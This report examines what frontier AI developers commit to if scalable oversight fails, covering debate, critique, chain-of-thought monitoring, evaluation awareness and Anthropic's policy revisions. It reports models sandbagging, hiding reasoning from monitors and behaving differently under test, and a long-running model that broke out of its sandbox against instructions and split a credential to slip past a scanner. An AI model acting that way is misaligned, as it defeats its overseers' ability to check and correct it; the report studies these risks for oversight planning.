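# What frontier AI developers say they will do if scalable oversight fails to keep pace

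## What scalable oversight is and what a fallback clause contains

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people correctly supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of the day, are counting on these methods for when their models outperform the specialists who check them. Many of these companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also published policies on severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release and eight set conditions for halting its development, mostly in connection with dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

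A fallback clause is a developer's written statement of what it will do if its oversight methods fall short or if it cannot show that a model is aligned, meaning that the model pursues the goals its developers intend. The developer might pause, keep the model away from work that people cannot check, or turn to other evidence, such as studies of the model's internal computations.

### Why people struggle to judge the work

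Today's models learn much of their behaviour from human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. The method assumes that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how far that assumption holds. People can perform some tasks themselves, so they can show the model what to do. They can't perform others but can still recognise success, as when someone who can't do a backflip sees that a robot has landed one. In a third group, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after hearing an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. For example, a person cannot judge a Go move proposed by AlphaZero, a program that plays at superhuman strength, without being roughly as strong a player.

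Another problem is the volume of AI-written code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that it could overwhelm human reviewers long before models produce anything that an expert with enough time could not understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75 percent or more of each company's new code.

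In both cases, training rewards what gets past the raters, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones raters are worst at spotting.

### The main remedies

AI-assisted critique gives a reviewer a second model that looks for faults in the first model's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one such critic, CriticGPT, built at OpenAI. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on their ratings of its comments. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. The human critics reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around fifty minutes on a typical example. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported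 fewer nonexistent ones, so the method still depends on a person who can tell valid criticisms from spurious ones.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers lie below a billion, which no judge can count. The opponent, who thinks the total is wrong, asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent challenges that one. After about thirty halvings, the debaters disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues based the method on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they treated whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

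The evidence so far is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a true and a false statement about little-known technologies, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, only modestly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Listening to a single AI adviser brought no gain. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 but seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4.

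*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies a different approach, in which a strong model is trained on labels produced by a weaker one. The weak model stands in for the future human supervisor. Its labels contain mistakes, and the hope is that the strong model will learn the intended task without copying them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on how well this can work. For good results, the weak model must perform well on new cases, its confidence must match its accuracy, and training must stop before the strong model starts to copy its errors.

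Developers can also monitor a model's reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another model can check these steps for mistakes or bad intent, and researchers call the reliability of such detection monitorability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) observes that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models often state what they intend. A related technique rewards individual reasoning steps during training. This suits mathematics, where a step is right or wrong, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that open-ended work by AI agents often has no steps that can be checked this way.

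Testing any of these remedies requires somebody who knows the right answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) therefore tested a design called sandwiching, which uses tasks where a model beats ordinary people but not experts. The ordinary people work with the model, and an expert or an answer key scores them. On hard exam questions and a timed reading test, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant's own score by about 10 points and their own unaided score by up to 36. The trial had only five people per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group for doing too well alone.

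Bodkin and colleagues found no frontier developer that had documented using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

### Why alignment plans depend on oversight

Developers want AI to do much of the work of aligning future models. OpenAI made this the centre of its plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which said that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI proposed to build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher" and then run it at enormous scale. Even the first step, building the researcher, depends on scalable oversight, because OpenAI intended to train it on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems.

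Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe how such a plan would work. Each generation of AI agents, together with human researchers, gathers evidence on whether the next generation is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the evidence is good enough, the next generation is put to work and assesses its own successor. Some of the tasks involved are crisp, such as proving a theorem, but people make systematic errors when judging the fuzzy ones, such as working out how much an honesty test on a weak model reveals about a strong one.

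Combining the evidence is harder still. Suppose ten research papers each provide evidence that halves the odds that the next model is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they cut the odds about a thousandfold. If all ten share one mistaken assumption, they may establish almost nothing, even though no reviewer can find an error in any one of them. Debate can handle the prime-number dispute because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong. Probabilistic evidence with hidden overlaps is harder to divide this way, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing protocol recombines it satisfactorily.

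Oversight fails to keep pace when a model's capability grows faster than its developer's ability to judge the model's work or show that the model is aligned. Some experimental evidence supports this concern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. When oversight fails, researchers may know that they have found no way to align the next model, or they may have a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. In the second case, the company would see no reason to invoke a fallback, which matters a great deal for how the clause should be worded.

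### What the plans of 2023 offered in case of failure

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, with a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date and a target of solving the problem within four years. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that success would mean evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. If it fell short of very high confidence, it wrote, "we hope our findings let us and the community plan appropriately." The footnote included no measure that the company itself would take.

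Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) went further and described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely enough. In the intermediate one, safety takes a substantial scientific effort. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot work and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" case, it might instead steer its efforts towards safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Anthropic accepted that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that it should assume it could be in a bad one unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

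That puts the burden of proof in the right place, but Anthropic did not specify what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. It did announce plans for "externally legible commitments" to develop models past a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met. Six months later, it issued the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk.

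### The five parts of a clause

A complete fallback clause has a trigger, a standard of evidence, an action, a decision-maker and a condition for resuming. The following clause is invented; no company has adopted it.

> Once the company's most capable model can, without human help, complete research tasks that take a specialist a week, the company will test its reviewers every three months. Outside specialists will plant 100 serious errors in the model's research work, and the company must show that its reviewers, using its oversight tools, find at least 90. If it cannot show this, it will stop using the model for research on successor models and stop training the successor. An outside auditor appointed by the board decides whether the company has passed. Work resumes once the reviewers have passed two quarterly tests in a row on fresh errors.

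The trigger is the model's ability to do a week's research alone. With a vaguer trigger, such as "if our models become too capable to supervise", the company could maintain indefinitely that the condition had not been met. Tying the trigger to a level of capability rather than the discovery of a failure also matters, because a company with a convincing but wrong safety assessment would never discover the failure.

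The standard of evidence is that reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted errors. The company has to supply the proof, so a skipped test counts against it. Without a standard, a statement of confidence from the company would be enough. Even with this one, reviewers who really catch only 85 percent of errors would pass a single test by luck about one time in ten. Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems doing research to make mistakes that do not resemble human ones, so a good score on humanlike errors is weak evidence that reviewers would catch the others.

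Without the action, the clause only commits the company to measuring something. Vague wording weakens it in a similar way. If the company had promised only to withhold the model from customers, it could still use the model internally to build the next one, which the clause is meant to prevent.

If the clause omits the auditor, the decision whether to stop falls by default to the people who run the project, who have the most to lose from stopping. Nobody outside the project would be able to contradict them.

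The condition for resuming determines when the pause ends. Without it, managers could lift the pause after a week, or repeat the test until the reviewers passed by luck. Requiring two passes in a row reduces the chance that those 85-percent reviewers pass by luck from one in ten to about one in a hundred. A stated condition also makes the pause easier to start, because managers know what will end it.

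Bodkin and colleagues propose a mechanism that has all five parts. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to the way a model is trained, and the staff responsible must explain it without AI help. A failing grade halts development of that piece, and any release that depends on it, until the staff repair the gap and the auditors verify the repair. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release anything. The auditors do not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because the industry generally cannot. A team could therefore pass every audit without knowing whether its model is aligned.

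### Specific, binding, credible

A clause can contain all five parts and still be worth little. Three tests help to tell.

A clause is specific if an outsider could tell whether its trigger had occurred. The invented clause is only moderately specific. The auditor would know the test results, but only the company would know when its model first managed a week's research unaided, unless it had to publish that too. Real companies publish a lot about how much of their research AI performs, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

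A clause is binding only if something stops the company from ignoring or rewriting it, such as a law, a contract, or an outside body with the power to refuse. The invented clause has none of these. The board that appoints the auditor can presumably dismiss the auditor, and the company can issue a new version of its policy whenever it likes. Anthropic did so in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

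A clause is credible if the company would follow it even when doing so put it at a disadvantage. Reputation helps, because breaking a public promise attracts scrutiny. But a heavy penalty also gives a company a reason never to declare that its model has reached the threshold, and Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Under the invented clause, a company that failed one test would lose at least six months while its rivals went on training, and its managers would know this when they decided whether the model could do a week's work alone.

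## Signs that oversight is falling behind

A company can check whether its oversight still works in several ways. It can test overseers against stronger models and record how often the overseers win, compare people's verdicts with and without AI help, or measure how often a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches misbehaviour. It can also count the failures discovered only after testing has ended. Any of these measurements could trigger a fallback clause, as long as it worsens before oversight fails outright.

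### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between two AI models. They called the overseer the Guard and the model it oversees, usually the more capable of the two, the Houdini. They turned the win rates between many pairs of models into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, so that each model had one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The difference between two scores gives the expected result:

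> Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)), where the gap is the Houdini's score minus the Guard's. The chance is 50 percent when the scores are level, 24 percent at a gap of 200 points, about 9 percent at 400, and about 1 percent at 800.

These scores measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. They expected that as general ability increased, skill at a game would stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern.

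They then ran four games that stand in for real oversight problems. The success rates below are their estimates for a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Guard's estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers, who vote to eliminate suspects | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge of its assigned side over three rounds | 51.7% |
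| Backdoor Code | Slip a hidden flaw into a program that still passes its ordinary tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company while another model monitors it | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other three games. The two lowest figures happen to be close to the 9 percent given by the plain formula, but the formula's 400 points measure skill at the game, while the 400 points here measure general ability.

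The estimates also assume that the developer moves to stronger models in steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and both gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step succeeds 50 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together, and three equal steps succeed about 56 percent of the time together. Without the initial advantage, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps less than 6 percent, so adding intermediate overseers lowers the chance of success.

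How quickly each side's skill rises with general ability may be more useful to a developer than the success rates. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, although Wargames still had the lowest success rate. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis' skill rose steeply while the Guards' barely moved. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding a working one. A company that ran contests like these with its own models and reviewers would see the stronger side pulling ahead before the overseers began to lose regularly.

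The absolute numbers deserve less weight. Engels and colleagues prompted the models to deceive rather than training them to, the escape was role play, and the backdoors were simpler than real ones. The success rates come from fitted lines and depend on the assumption that the steps are independent. The models, which include GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

### Newer tests of debate and critique

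Later experiments suggest that the best method depends on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative format, in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step and the judge checks the consensus they reach. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average with the cooperative format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The paper suggests that stronger judges can extract useful information from opposing arguments, while weaker ones find an agreed chain of steps easier to verify.

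The result rests on one pair of consultants, because the researchers left out a second pair for which the judge's strength made no significant difference. If it holds up, a company that picks its method by testing today's reviewers on today's models could choose the wrong one, because human judges become the weak judges as models improve. The cooperative format also gives less protection if both consultants make the same mistake, since neither has a reason to challenge it.

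*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studies the use of a weak judge's verdicts to train a stronger model, the step where bad oversight does lasting damage. It finds that the judge's labels are better after a debate than after hearing one adviser or seeing only the answer. It also cites an earlier finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics. A developer could track whether its models' answers are becoming harder to criticise faster than the models are improving as critics.

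Most people use AI by asking one model and deciding whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which human and AI judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate when the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The proposed remedy is to ignore how persuasive the model is and accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through.

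None of these studies fully covers the hardest cases. Carro and colleagues, whose human judges improved after reading debates, point out that the researchers assigned the statements their debaters argued for. The results therefore measure average performance, not how judges fare when a model can choose whichever false claim it defends best. The AI judges in that study were also not much weaker than the debaters, so the test provides little evidence about judging across a wide gap in ability.

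### Whether a model's reasoning gives it away

A weak overseer can do much better if it can read the stronger model's chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that GPT-4o could effectively monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Much of OpenAI's oversight now depends on this advantage, so the company has tried to measure how long it lasts.

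OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor with a measure called g-mean², which is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 80 percent of the harmless ones scores 0.72. Flagging half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

There are three kinds of tests, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) also uses them. In each, a separate monitor reads the reasoning without seeing the final answer. Intervention tests change something in the question, for instance by adding a hint that points to one answer, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the model. Process tests check whether the reasoning contains the steps the task requires, such as the intermediate results in a proof. Outcome-property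 tests check whether the monitor can predict some feature of the final response from the reasoning.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's datasets and the code for the score. They also added a way to keep chance variation from being mistaken for the effect of a hint. Outsiders can therefore repeat the measurement on other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for Beam and compares it with GLM-5.3-Flash, partly because GLM-5.3-Flash shows its full chain of thought. When a developer hides a model's reasoning, outsiders can't run these tests and have to rely on the developer's own results.

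Those results were once reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and that longer-thinking models tended to be more monitorable. Reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

Controllability, a related measurement, is how well a model can change its written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding a certain word while it solves a problem. A model that can do this might also be able to leave out something incriminating. OpenAI proposed the measure as an early warning, but cautioned that a low score would not guarantee that monitoring works. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that a March 2026 study by OpenAI and several universities tested 13 models on more than 13,000 such tasks, with scores from 0.1 percent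 to about 15.4 percent. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depends on the kind of control and the kind of test. Controllability is therefore a clue at best, and too indirect to be the only basis for a fallback clause.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra controlled 60.9 percent, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes these figures from the model's system card, the safety document that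 accompanies a release.

OpenAI tested three monitors. One sees only the reasoning, one sees only the actions and outputs, and one sees everything. Astra tends to write less reasoning than earlier models, which leaves the reasoning-only monitor with less evidence. When the prompt mentions that a monitor is reading the reasoning, Astra can shorten its reasoning disproportionately on forbidden tasks. OpenAI uses the monitor that sees everything in production, and Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the company, wrote that monitors which see both reasoning and actions still work reliably.

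The results on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, are more troubling. When told to sandbag without getting caught, Astra did so. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Many company policies require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, so a model that can hide its ability from those tests can prevent the safeguards from taking effect. In most of these experiments, however, OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. The findings therefore show what Astra can do but provide little evidence that it does so unprompted.

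OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide useful reasoning in ordinary-looking text. When the model had to solve extra mathematics problems in secret, the monitor with access to everything caught it every time. The company therefore expects the danger to be largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing much down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on that limit. Its experiments found that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still leave out a key factor that influenced the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute also examined Astra but could not complete its tests of whether the model can evade monitors while working as an agent.

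The cause of the decline matters for any trigger. Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence, and ruled out both direct training pressure on the reasoning and changes to the model's design. If he is right, monitorability will keep falling as models improve, even if developers do nothing careless. OpenAI warned in the system card that similar declines in later generations would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that models in general "have become increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable."

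### Failures that the tests missed

Astra's decline showed up in tests, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes failures that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI had given staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

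In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it off the internet, then published its method for the contest. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but other contestants had already seen the method and went on to use it.

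In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its command because it contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. It explained in its reasoning and to the user that it was getting around the scanner. The reasoning was readable, but the safeguards checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself.

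OpenAI withdrew access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One of the missed actions was a command that timed out but would otherwise have shut down every process the model had permission to stop.

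OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. It did not say what share of bad actions the monitor caught, and a replay does not reproduce a session exactly. The new tests cover failures that have already happened, but a model that works for longer may fail in other ways. Supervised, limited use revealed failures that the test suite missed, so a clause triggered only by a failed test would never have come into force here. That is a good argument for also triggering the clause when a serious failure occurs in use that testing did not predict.

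### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes tests less informative. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, measures it by counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested and by asking it directly to tell tests from real use. Some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers evaluators care about arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test.

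In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of a new training method. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that the method cut covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in the model o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. But the trained models also speculated more openly that they were being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions rose when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from the models' reasoning and fell when they added such thoughts. The trained models may therefore have behaved better partly because they suspected a test.

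Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study published on 3 November by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. They compared how six models behaved on a test called "Respecting Warnings" with how they behaved in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, against 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use. Yet all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

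The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8 percent of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, which would make it right to ignore the warning. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models is a small sample.

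Together, the two studies mean that a developer can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that awareness can make test results look too good or too bad. It also notes that models which scored better on the warnings test tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank models even though its absolute scores were wrong. A ranking is enough for choosing between two versions of a model, but a clause such as "stop if the failure rate exceeds 2 percent" requires an accurate absolute score.

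The problem also grows with each generation, because more capable models are better at spotting artificial data and obstacles that look planted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case reported by Anthropic in which an independent evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Under a clause that puts the burden of proof on the company, an outcome like that would count as a failed test.

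### No number for failure

No developer appears to have published a number at which it would consider its oversight to have failed. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties its requirements to levels of capability and asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group of company leaders recommends what is sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI and the coding company Magic, unlike most others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. But benchmark scores measure the model and don't directly show whether the people and tools checking it can keep up.

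OpenAI came closest to naming the right quantity in November, when it proposed that permission to go past a first shared capability limit, based partly on perplexity, should depend on monitorability. It did not say what score would be required, though it has its own published measure of monitorability. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that the original proposal did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves the company to decide when that is needed.

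There are good reasons for not naming a threshold score. A g-mean² score of 0.25 means that the monitor is guessing, but the measure doesn't show whether 0.6 or 0.9 is safe. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of sabotage and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sessions, which gives it an excellent score of 0.98. If one session in 100,000 involves sabotage, a million sessions contain ten cases, and the monitor will probably catch all of them. It will also raise about 10,000 false alarms, roughly a thousand for each real case. The staff who must check the alarms may well miss the real cases, so whether the oversight works depends on them as much as on the score.

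A count of observed failures is an unreliable sign of whether oversight is keeping pace, because it can improve while oversight gets worse. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or it may have misbehaved just as often while the monitor caught half as much, which could happen if it wrote down less incriminating reasoning. The first explanation has some support, since Astra also did better on tests that look directly at its behaviour, but the flags alone can't show which is right. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

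A developer can separate the two explanations by planting misbehaviour and recording what share the monitor catches, much as errors are planted for reviewers in the invented clause. That share falls when detection gets worse, however well the model behaves otherwise, so it is a better trigger than a count of incidents.

The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI under an agreement signed in November 2026. The team will assess four claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert the company's safeguards. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

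## Anthropic's pledge to pause and what replaced it

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Until February 2026, the policy contained a promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic replaced that promise with public goals, regular risk reports, and a duty to delay its models only in certain competitive situations.

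### The promise in versions 1 and 2

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls. Anthropic said these levels implied that it would pause training whenever its models outgrew its ability to put the controls in place. It had to assess its models at least every three months, and its tests had to leave a sixfold margin of further scaling before a model became dangerous.

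The policy's rules were precise enough to make lapses easy to see. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four from the first year. For example, the latest tests finished three days late, and the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that none of the lapses had created more than minimal risk.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but loosened the rules around it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic no longer had to run tests fixed in advance, but had to make an affirmative case, backed by evidence, that each model was far enough from any capability threshold. The company explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that the science was not yet advanced enough to determine how large a margin to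 require. It also extended the interval between full assessments to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last revision of version 2, still contained the company's promise that it would neither train nor release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptably low.

The part that mattered most for oversight concerned AI that does AI research and development (R&D). From March 2025, it had two thresholds. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the pace of scaling. Once a model crossed AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had mitigated them.

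Combined with the general promise, this worked as a fallback clause. If Anthropic could not explain how it had contained a model that might have goals of its own, it lacked a required safeguard and was not supposed to keep training or releasing such models. The clause had a trigger, an action and an implied condition for resuming. It was weaker on the standard of evidence and on who decided, because Anthropic itself judged whether its case was good enough.

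On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

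### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic explains the rewrite in the new policy's introduction. The old version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

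Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also stops fixing future controls in advance. For each capability threshold, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Two of the four thresholds relate to oversight, and the table gives them from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

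| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
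| Automated R&D | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to check the logs, assess alignment with the help of interpretability, improve its internal search for ways around its safeguards, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that users, thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

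Nothing in the middle column requires Anthropic to stop. The company writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the standards in the right-hand column, although it uses them to guide its planning and lobbying.

The threshold for misaligned systems covers models that have wide access to sensitive assets and some independence and capacity for subterfuge. For now, Anthropic expects it to apply mainly to models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence used to assess them. At first, a developer might argue only that its models are not capable enough. As that becomes less convincing, it would need other support, such as limits on what models can access, review of their code, monitoring, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive.

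Under version 3, Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but does not guarantee it, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing." Such manipulation is one of the main ways oversight would fail. Under version 2, once a model had crossed AI R&D-4, its ability to manipulate tests would have undermined the affirmative case Anthropic needed to continue.

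The recommendation for automated R&D is far more demanding. Security should roughly match the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and controls on insiders should apply even to the chief executive. Anthropic also recommends very high standards of evidence for the claim that the models are not dangerous, because by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might manipulate it.

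### What counts as automated research

Anthropic would reach the automated R&D threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of AI research.

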